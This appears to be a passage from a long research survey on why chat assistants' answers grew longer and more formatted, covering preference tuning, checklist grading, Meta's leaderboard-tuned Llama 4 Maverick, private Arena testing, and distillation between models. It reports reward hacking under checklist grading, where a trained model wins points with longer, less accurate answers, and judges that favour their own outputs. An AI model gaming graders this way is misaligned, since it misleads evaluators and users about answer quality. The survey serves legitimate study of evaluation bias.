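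A labeler's preference for length was still affecting training in 2025. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a model trained on preferences labeled by GPT-4o with one trained on preferences labeled by a crude rule that assumes the bigger model's answer is better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval's prompts, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o's preference for length.

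### Grading by checklist

Developers increasingly replace a single overall judgment with a checklist, or rubric, of things a good answer should contain. A judge marks each item as present or absent, and the reward is the weighted share of items present:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. This should make it harder to win points with empty style. But a longer answer has more chances to satisfy an item, and unless the list includes faults with negative weights, extra text costs nothing.

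In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to give concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 medical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 505 characters to 1,904, and Qwen's from 823 to 2,518. Scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. The text was in Chinese, so 1,000 characters hold considerably more content than 1,000 letters of English.

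That is enough to change the order of close competitors, but not to overturn a ranking. Adjusting the scores of all ten models on the benchmark for length left their order unchanged on scenarios built from real laboratory records. On simpler written cases, the adjustment moved Kimi-K3 into second place, ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which had led it by 0.011. The gain from longer answers may also be legitimate, since a model that writes more about a patient can mention more of what a doctor needs to know.

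*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) seems to contradict this result. It found nearly identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868) for one model's short answers, about 230 characters each, and another model's answers, which were 2.3 times as long. Yet on any single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with typical correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. The paper's explanation is that judges reward the items an answer covers, and a terse writer can cover as many as a wordy one.

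The two findings are compatible, but the clinical one matters more for training because reinforcement learning compares a model's answers with other answers by the same model. If writing more is the easiest way for that model to cover another item, its answers will get longer, even if a different model could cover the item in fewer words.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using checklists in which every item had a positive weight. The model improved mostly on items that check whether something is present, and those items were associated with longer answers that made more claims. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without one preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete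 but less accurate, relevant and concise.

When GPT-4o mini checked the items, it gave the model many undeserved points, for instance for satisfying only half of a two-part item. A stronger grader made far fewer such mistakes, but the preference for the original model remained because the checklist left out faults such as padding and false statements.

### Before and after preference tuning

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Tülu models as well as the finished ones, so outsiders can see what preference tuning changed. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) gives Tülu 2's average answer lengths on AlpacaEval before and after preference tuning with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset.

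| Tülu 2 model | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,248 | 1,437 | +15% |
| 13 billion | 1,034 | 1,414 | +37% |
| 70 billion | 1,011 | 1,414 | +40% |

The two larger models began with shorter answers and ended at the same length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports an independent repetition that made the 13-billion-parameter model's answers 40% to 45% longer.

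Earlier training stages largely set the length of a model's answers, and preference tuning added to it. Zephyr-Beta, another 7-billion-parameter model, went through DPO with the same comparisons and much the same settings as the smallest Tülu, but its answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice as long. It had a different base model, Mistral's, and had learned from different example answers.

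Tülu's knowledge and math scores changed little as its answers got longer. The largest model went from 67.3 to 67.8 on a broad knowledge test and from 73.0 to 71.5 on grade-school math, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. The knowledge and math tests mostly check final answers, so they wouldn't measure a clearer explanation or a useful extra tip. But their scores do rule out a large gain in knowledge as the reason the answers grew longer.

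Length accounts for only part of the higher win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) repeated the comparison with reference answers of similar length to the model's own. In one case, the gain from DPO shrank by about a third, from 4.73 percentage points to 3.20.

Tülu's developers later chose a version of DPO that divides by answer length. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), this version had the best overall results in their tests. Lambert's before-and-after example showed that an answer could still become longer and gain lists and bold labels under that method.

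If each round of preference tuning made answers 40% longer, two rounds would nearly double their length, which is about as much as answers to exam questions grew between 2023 and early 2025. Developers retrain their assistants repeatedly, and they sometimes use existing models' answers to train the next one. But outsiders can't check whether the effect accumulated this way in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't publish the intermediate versions.

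### When answers stay the same length

Some evidence suggests that answers don't keep getting longer with each round of preference tuning. The researchers who lengthened Tülu 2's answers by 40% to 45% also applied ordinary DPO to one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which had already been through RLHF and DPO at Meta. Its answers stayed the same length, which the researchers suggest was because Meta had already trained it thoroughly. Perhaps its answers were already about as long as the comparisons rewarded.

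Formatting may keep increasing after answers stop getting longer. When Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to a Llama 3 assistant that already used plenty of bold type and lists, it used even more of both. They used their own reward models to score new answers from the assistant itself, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

BLOOMZ's 2% increase and the shorter answers from balanced Stack Exchange data are also exceptions. The second is more informative because the same algorithm lengthened answers with one set of comparisons and shortened them with another, so RLHF doesn't automatically make answers longer. The effect on length depends on what the comparisons reward, what the reward model learns from them, and how the assistant wrote before RLHF.

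The added text also varies in usefulness. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), one of the first studies to notice that answers were getting longer, found that people preferred the longer answers produced by preference training. But some of those answers still contained invented facts, and the study could not establish that the trained models had become more knowledgeable or more accurate.

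## Did developers tune their assistants to leaderboards?

Meta tuned a model for a leaderboard at least once. In April 2025 it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, where the model gave long, emoji-filled answers and ranked second. The version Meta released to the public was less expressive and ranked 32nd. Other developers also had the means and good reasons to tune for votes, but there is little direct evidence that they changed their public assistants' style to climb the ranking.

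A leaderboard can affect a model in several ways. A developer can enter multiple unreleased versions and ship the one voters like best. It can train on the site's prompts and votes, so that the model learns what visitors ask and which answers win. It can also choose training data and rewards that seem likely to earn a high rank, without using any of the site's data.

### The two versions of Maverick

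Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5. In its post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta emphasized that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher.

People who used Maverick outside the Arena found that it behaved very differently, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called the Arena version's character "juvenile", but thought the model on other services was quite smart and had a reasonable tone. Meta explained the difference in its own post. The "experimental chat version" on the Arena was a different model from the one that people could download.

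Within days Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In an example from Surge AI, someone asked the model "what time is it?" and it replied with several bulleted options, bold type and emojis, but no answer. Surge AI sells human-rated training data, so it has an interest in criticizing free public votes. Users quickly noticed that the released version lacked this expressive style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

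None of these reports includes counts, so it's unclear how large the difference was. The battles are public, so a researcher could give the same prompts to the released Maverick and compare lengths, list items and emojis. The emojis were the most noticeable part of the style, but they probably weren't what won the votes, since emojis had almost no effect in Arena's own regression.

Arena also added the released Maverick to the leaderboard. By April 12 it was in 32nd place, and AiNews reports that it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder points out that the gaps between neighboring models were often tiny, so the fall of 30 places may make the difference look larger than it was.

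Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If the two versions had differed only in those features, the experimental one should have fallen much closer to the released one. So either voters liked something else about its manner, such as its chattiness, or it also gave better answers. When Arena added tone and emojis to the adjustment later that month, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 both dropped in rank, which fits the first explanation. But Arena didn't run the adjustment specifically to compare the two Mavericks, and the experimental one may still have given better answers.

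### What Meta and Arena said

Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it "also performs well on LM Arena". These statements do not show whether Meta aimed for a high rank or got one as a side effect of making the model more conversational.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions from standard benchmarks. He said the model's quality was uneven because other companies' services were still adjusting their setups.

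In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta hadn't interpreted Arena's policy as Arena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the existing rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model experimental. But Meta hadn't explained that the score didn't apply to the model it was releasing.

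A few weeks later, in a podcast interview that Willison excerpted, Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He was arguing that benchmarks like Arena are easy to game. He said Meta preferred to rely on what users of its own products said they wanted and on how they behaved.

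This is the clearest statement from any developer that tuning a model for Arena works. It also means that the best-documented leaderboard style never reached the downloadable model. The released Maverick was still fairly wordy. Its answers to science exam questions were about 30% longer than those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If Zuckerberg's account is right, tuning for Arena didn't cause that increase.

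We also don't know how Meta produced the experimental version's style. *The Llama 4 herd* describes the general post-training method as light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO to fix remaining problems with answer quality. It doesn't mention Arena's votes or prompts. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a commentary from the same week, blames either Arena's rankings or a similar ranking process Meta used in fine-tuning. Meta could have produced much the same style with its own paid raters, since people outside Arena also favor fuller answers.

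### Choosing among unreleased versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased models tested on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such testing was, using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals did.

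"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for unreleased models in 5,800 battles collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. It identified 27 versions from Meta, all tested in March just before the Llama 4 release. Meta had 16 more on Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10, mostly versions of Gemini, and Amazon also tested many. Reka, a small startup, had one, and university labs had none.

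Testing many versions helps because the best of several scores is usually well above their average. If $N$ versions have measured scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$E\big[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)\big] = \beta + c_N s$$

The constant $c_N$ grows slowly with the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

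| Versions tested | Expected gain if $s$ = 10 points | Expected gain if $s$ = 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 10 | 15 | 46 |
| 27 | 20 | 60 |

The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on how much the scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their figures conflict. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Under the formula, these gains require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, respectively.

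Arena objected that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of variance and was unrelated to real Arena scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles. That could still matter near the top of the leaderboard, because second and fifth place were only 15 points apart in a table Willison reproduced in mid-April 2025.

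Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good and differ only by luck. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would typically get a score 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above its true one. This advantage would disappear as more votes came in, because they wouldn't repeat the same chance error.

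But real versions of an assistant differ. Suppose a developer tests a terse version and a warmer one that uses more lists, and voters choose the second 55% of the time. That is a rating gap of 35 points, and it would remain with more votes. Arena defends pre-release testing by arguing that it helps developers identify their best models and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. Since "best" here means the version that voters prefer, the same testing could also lead a developer to release an assistant with a popular style.

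Singh and colleagues describe this as most likely near the end of development, when a company often has several candidates that perform similarly overall but do well on different tasks because of differences in post-training. A clear lead on Arena can then decide which one the company releases. Style is less likely to decide the choice if one candidate is much more accurate than the others.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports an experiment with private testing on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Those margins also overlap, but the experiment shows how a developer could gain several places by picking the higher-scoring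 of two nearly equal versions.

Arena also disputed that it had shown favoritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. That implies only about three to five each for xAI and OpenAI over the same period. Choosing among variants tested on Arena could have had a large effect on Meta's experimental model, but OpenAI therefore had much less scope to do this in early 2025.

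In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison was disappointed with Arena's first response. Arena had emphasized that it published only the score of the model that a company released, but Willison objected that a company could test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. Willison wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tested and how the others had scored. Arena agreed that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

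### What happened before 2025

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing was common earlier. One of Google's experimental Gemini models took first place on November 14, 2024. A new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead back for Google the next day. They argue that a company could hardly top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it had been testing several versions at once. That seems likely, but it doesn't show whether the versions differed in style or whether Google used Arena votes to choose between them.

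The November 2024 version of GPT-4o also ended a year-long plateau in the length of OpenAI's answers to science exam questions. Unlike Meta, OpenAI entered the model that people used in ChatGPT, so a change that won votes also reached the public. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have tuned the model to the leaderboard, but a single coincidence is weak evidence because new versions usually change in many ways.

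GPT-4o still reached second place on the leaderboard after the March 2025 update that reduced its emojis. If OpenAI had been adding emojis to win votes, it would have had little reason to use fewer. The update also brought other improvements, so the model's rank doesn't show how voters felt about the change in style.

### Training on the site's data

Developers also get data from Arena. When a company runs its own model for the site, every prompt sent to that model passes through the company's servers. Singh and colleagues estimate, based on the models' shares of battles, that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data this way and Google 19.2%. They put the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic at 62.8%.

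Arena said the paper undercounted open models by leaving out those with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma, and put the open share at 40.9%. The published paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and fully open-source ones at 8.9%, for a similar total of 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies tend to have several of them.

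Prompts are useful for training even without votes. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that had December's prompts had already seen some of January's. But to learn from Arena what kind of answer people like, a developer also needs votes. Arena's policy let companies request 20% of the data involving their models, including visitors' preferences, and the site has published large sets of votes that anyone can use.

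Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, each with the same amount of training but a different proportion of Arena examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, 500 difficult prompts that visitors had submitted to the site. They also ran the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

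| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Arena replied that this doesn't prove a gain on its leaderboard, because a language model, rather than people, judged the answers. The objection is fair, and it matters particularly for style, since in an earlier analysis an Arena-Hard judge's overall scores followed its style ratings almost perfectly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from style that the judge rated more highly than Arena's voters would. The Arena examples may also have taught the model to handle ordinary chat better, since the rest of its training data included a lot of math, code and multilingual text.

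The experiment shows that a developer could benefit from training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do so, but they infer this from the value of a high rank. They also point out that a company can use the data indirectly, for example to choose its mix of training data. Outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

### Aiming for a higher rank

xAI offers another possible example of tuning for a leaderboard, though it involves coding instead of chat. AI CERTs recounts a July 2025 report by Business Insider about contractor projects meant to raise Grok 3's rank on a coding leaderboard. Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena, where visitors compare web applications that two models have built. LMArena's chief executive called this kind of data collection a normal part of model development. If the report is right,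 xAI was paying to improve its position on a leaderboard, but better web applications have little to do with emojis or bullet points in conversation.

LMArena has said that it had run more than 300 pre-release tests by the time it became a company, which is good evidence that developers wanted the feedback. It has also said that every vote "has shaped real-world AI performance and development", but that claim is less reliable because the company had good reason to emphasize its influence.

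Adjusting for style hardly changed the top of the leaderboard in the April 2025 table that Willison reproduced. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 stayed tied for second, and Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped from second to fourth. This suggests that style was not the main reason the top models were ahead. But they may all have adopted a similar style by then, in which case the adjustment would have lowered their scores by similar amounts and left their order unchanged, even if each company had tuned its model for votes.

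Anthropic is the clearest exception among the large developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on the Arena at the end of April 2025, although Willison and Zuckerberg thought highly of it. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke attributes results like this to the difference between judging an isolated answer and getting work done, where a long, friendly reply is less useful. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exam answers were also much longer than its predecessor's, even though it lacked the high Arena rank that might have explained the change.

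## How did GPT-4's style pass into other chat models?

Many open chat models took on the style of OpenAI's assistants because developers trained them on those assistants' answers. Less capable OpenAI models generated most of that text, and GPT-4 generated only a small share. GPT-4 had more influence as a judge, because developers used its scores to choose which answers other models would learn to imitate. Copying explains how the style spread to other developers' models, but not why OpenAI's own answers changed.

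### How a student model picks up style

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes answers to a large set of prompts, and a developer fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) on them. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{C}}\ \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of prompts $x$ and teacher's answers $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student would write the same answer. Training raises that probability token by token and gives each token the same weight, whether it is in "Here are some tips" or in a person's name. But the stock phrase appears far more often. If a fifth of 50,000 answers end with a paragraph that starts with "Overall", training repeats that kind of ending 10,000 times, while the capital of Tanzania may appear only once.

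An early version of the Zephyr model learned from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. It copied GPT-3.5 Turbo's habit of beginning answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues filtered out answers like these and kept about 200,000 of the dialogues.

### The main datasets

The answer lengths below come from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) and the papers that introduced UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The last two rows are human-written datasets, included for comparison.

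| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Size | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model | 52,002 examples | 65 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 examples | 162 |
| ShareGPT (a public copy) | Mostly ChatGPT | 168,864 conversation segments | 358 |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,468,352 dialogues | 309 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 different models | 255,864 answers | 305 |
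| Dolly | People | 15,011 examples | 91 |
| Open Assistant | People | 34,795 examples | 213 |

Alpaca came first, in March 2023. To build it, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 tasks written by people, used text-davinci-003 to generate thousands more and answer them, and fine-tuned Meta's smallest Llama model on the result. The data cost less than $500. Alpaca usually gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, which Taori and colleagues attribute to text-davinci-003's short answers. Distillation can therefore shorten a model's answers as well as lengthen them.

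Vicuna followed Alpaca two weeks later and learned from a wordier model, ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its developers collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted them. They converted the web pages back to Markdown, so Vicuna could learn ChatGPT's headers, bullets and bold type along with its words. LMSYS described Vicuna's answers as more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. They were also much longer, averaging 1,044 characters for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 396 for Alpaca on the same test prompts, according to *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). The ShareGPT answers may also have been more impressive than ChatGPT's usual ones, since people had chosen to post them.

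*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a set of conversations in which one copy of ChatGPT played the user, in place of a human, and another played the assistant.

*UltraFeedback* differed in collecting judgments as well as answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sent each of 63,967 prompts to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, then had GPT-4 score the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it would have answered about 24% of the prompts. The pool also included Alpaca, Vicuna and two models trained on UltraChat, all already trained on output from OpenAI's models.

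Zephyr's developers used both of the later datasets and no human labels. They first fine-tuned the model on UltraChat's examples, which came from GPT-3.5, and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser.

Long answers from an open model don't prove that it copied OpenAI. Open Assistant's human-written answers averaged 213 tokens, more than GPT-4's answers in GPT4-Alpaca. Fine-tuned models also don't exactly copy the length of the answers they are trained on. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 2 model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and another on the *LIMA* examples, which were more than twice as long. The two models wrote answers of similar length.

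Sometimes researchers asked for the style directly. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 1,000 Alpaca answers, and their instructions suggested it might "add bullet points". When GPT-4 judged the results, models trained on the rewritten answers beat models trained on the LIMA dataset in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%.

### Matching ChatGPT's manner but not its accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured how closely models trained on ChatGPT's answers copy its style. They collected answers from ShareGPT, public Discord channels and a research dataset, fine-tuned Llama models on up to 150 million tokens of them, and compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts.

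The last column compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers. Because ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way every time, this is roughly the best score an imitator could get.

| | Llama before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
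| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The best imitation models came very close to ChatGPT in their use of lists, answer length and tone. Tone needed the least training data, and 20 million tokens were enough to match it fully.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained on ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the answers from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that began with "Overall", but its explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was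 mostly right.

Imitation can transfer knowledge if the examples cover it. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same Llama on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling the test, its score rose to 27. Wang and colleagues found more benefit from general conversations. Training on ShareGPT raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama from 42.3 to 49.3 on a broad knowledge test and from 14.5 to 27.0 on grade-school math. They agree that the open models remained well behind ChatGPT, but their results suggest that the models gained more than style. Both papers are from 2023, when the imitating models were much weaker than the models they imitated.

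### GPT-4 as judge

GPT-4 also judged many of the models that had learned from OpenAI's answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model on the Alpaca dataset and another on GPT4-Alpaca, which replaces Alpaca's answers with longer ones from GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, the first model had a win rate of 21.9% and the second 63.1%. Their knowledge scores were much closer, at 45.0 and 46.9.

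GPT-4's general preference for long answers could account for much of that gain. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4's judgments of a model's answers and the average number of unique tokens in them. It's harder to show that GPT-4 favored its own style in particular.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were among the first to look for signs that models favor their own answers when acting as judges. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and an early Claude model gave its own a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, GPT-4 and Claude also favored some of their rivals, and the researchers had too little data to draw a conclusion. They pointed out that a controlled test is difficult because it's hard to rewrite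 an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found a stronger effect. GPT-4 preferred its own text in 59.3% of comparisons and the alternative in 18.0%, with the rest ambiguous. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 500 examples to recognize its own news summaries raised its preference for them from 30.2% to 85.1%. This suggests that recognizing text as its own leads a model to prefer it, though GPT-3.5 may have learned to choose its own summary whatever it was asked.

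A judge can also prefer its own answer because it fails to detect that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similar wrong answer from another model, and count only the excess as self-preference.

Distilled models benefited too. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students. The researchers scored how much each judge favored its own student over the average verdict of the two judges in a pair:

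| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students were equally good, a score of 28% would mean that each student won 64% of comparisons under its own judge and 36% under the other judge. So a developer who distilled from GPT-4o could gain a large advantage on a benchmark that GPT-4o judged.

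GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly favored their own students over each other's, perhaps because the two had similar styles or preferences. Li and colleagues also found more favoritism toward the smallest students. They suspect that small models learn mainly the features that recur across answers, such as format.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports a related bias in the Arena-Hard benchmark. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, GPT models ranked slightly higher than in human rankings, and Claude models ranked lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the difference.

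### Telling models apart

If a model trained on another model's answers inherits their style, a classifier should have trouble telling apart two models trained on the same answers. Sun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on UltraChat, a set of model-generated conversations. The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

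They also ran the reverse experiment, training two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama's chat version and the other on answers from Gemma's. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the teacher's answers affected the student's style far more than the student's base model did.

The style that student models inherit includes much more than Markdown. Sun and colleagues altered the answers of the five commercial assistants described earlier and retrained the classifier on each altered version.

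| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or Markdown | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier could tell which model wrote most answers from word choice alone. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often wrote "according to the text" or "based on the text". The classifier could still recognize the source of translated answers from their content and how it was arranged.

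Sun and colleagues then looked for models that resembled each other. They left one model out of the classifier's training, then had the classifier assign that model's answers to one of the others. It labeled 82.8% of Grok-2's answers as ChatGPT's, and often labeled Claude's and Gemini's answers as ChatGPT's too. It assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of AI-written text.

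These results don't show that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers. The classifier had to choose one of five models, so it would have matched even a completely original style to one of them. ChatGPT may also have had the most typical style of the group, which would make it the closest match for several unrelated models.

### Signs of copying in newer models

Some teacher models have easily recognizable habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) checked 200 answers from each of several teachers and found numbered "Step" headers in every answer from Llama 3.3 70B, about seven per answer. "Let's solve this step by step" appeared in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Finding the same habits in a student model would suggest that it was trained on that teacher's answers. Their absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a developer can suppress them with a customized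 prompt.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that recent Chinese models write more like Claude or GPT than their predecessors did. It used Burrows' Delta, a measure of how much two writers differ in their use of words. Two random halves of one model's texts differ by about 0.2. Nearly all the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 away from a Claude or GPT model, whereas the same companies' earlier releases were at least 0.27 away.

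MiniMax seemed to change which model it learned from. In news and opinion articles, its M2.5 was closest in style to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while its successor, M3, was closest to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the paper, these results are consistent with reported distillation but could have other explanations. The test used articles instead of chat answers, so it doesn't show whether the use of headers and bullets followed the same pattern.

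Similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. The scoring guide in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) treats shared opening phrases, closing phrases and list habits as signs of distillation, but two developers could arrive at the same habits independently if their raters liked the same things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared explanations of statistics questions and found that OpenAI's models were as similar in vocabulary to Anthropic's models as to one another (0.511 in both cases). Technical terms probably account for much of that similarity.

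Models have converged more in some respects than in others. Qiu and colleagues used a scale on which a score near 1 means that answers from two different models are about as alike as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.91 for meaning, 0.70 for list use, 0.36 for bold and italic type, and 0.34 for exact wording. Open-weight models may therefore have become similar in their use of lists while still differing in how much bold and italic type they use.

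### Chatbot text on the web

A model can also learn a chatbot's style without anyone deliberately distilling it. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and social media, and developers train new base models on pages collected from the web. By May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had assembled their large collection of ChatGPT conversations from public sources, without prompting ChatGPT themselves.

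That shows the text was available, but not that it changed later models. The 2024 base models that Sun and colleagues tested still used little formatting, but they weren't answering chat prompts.

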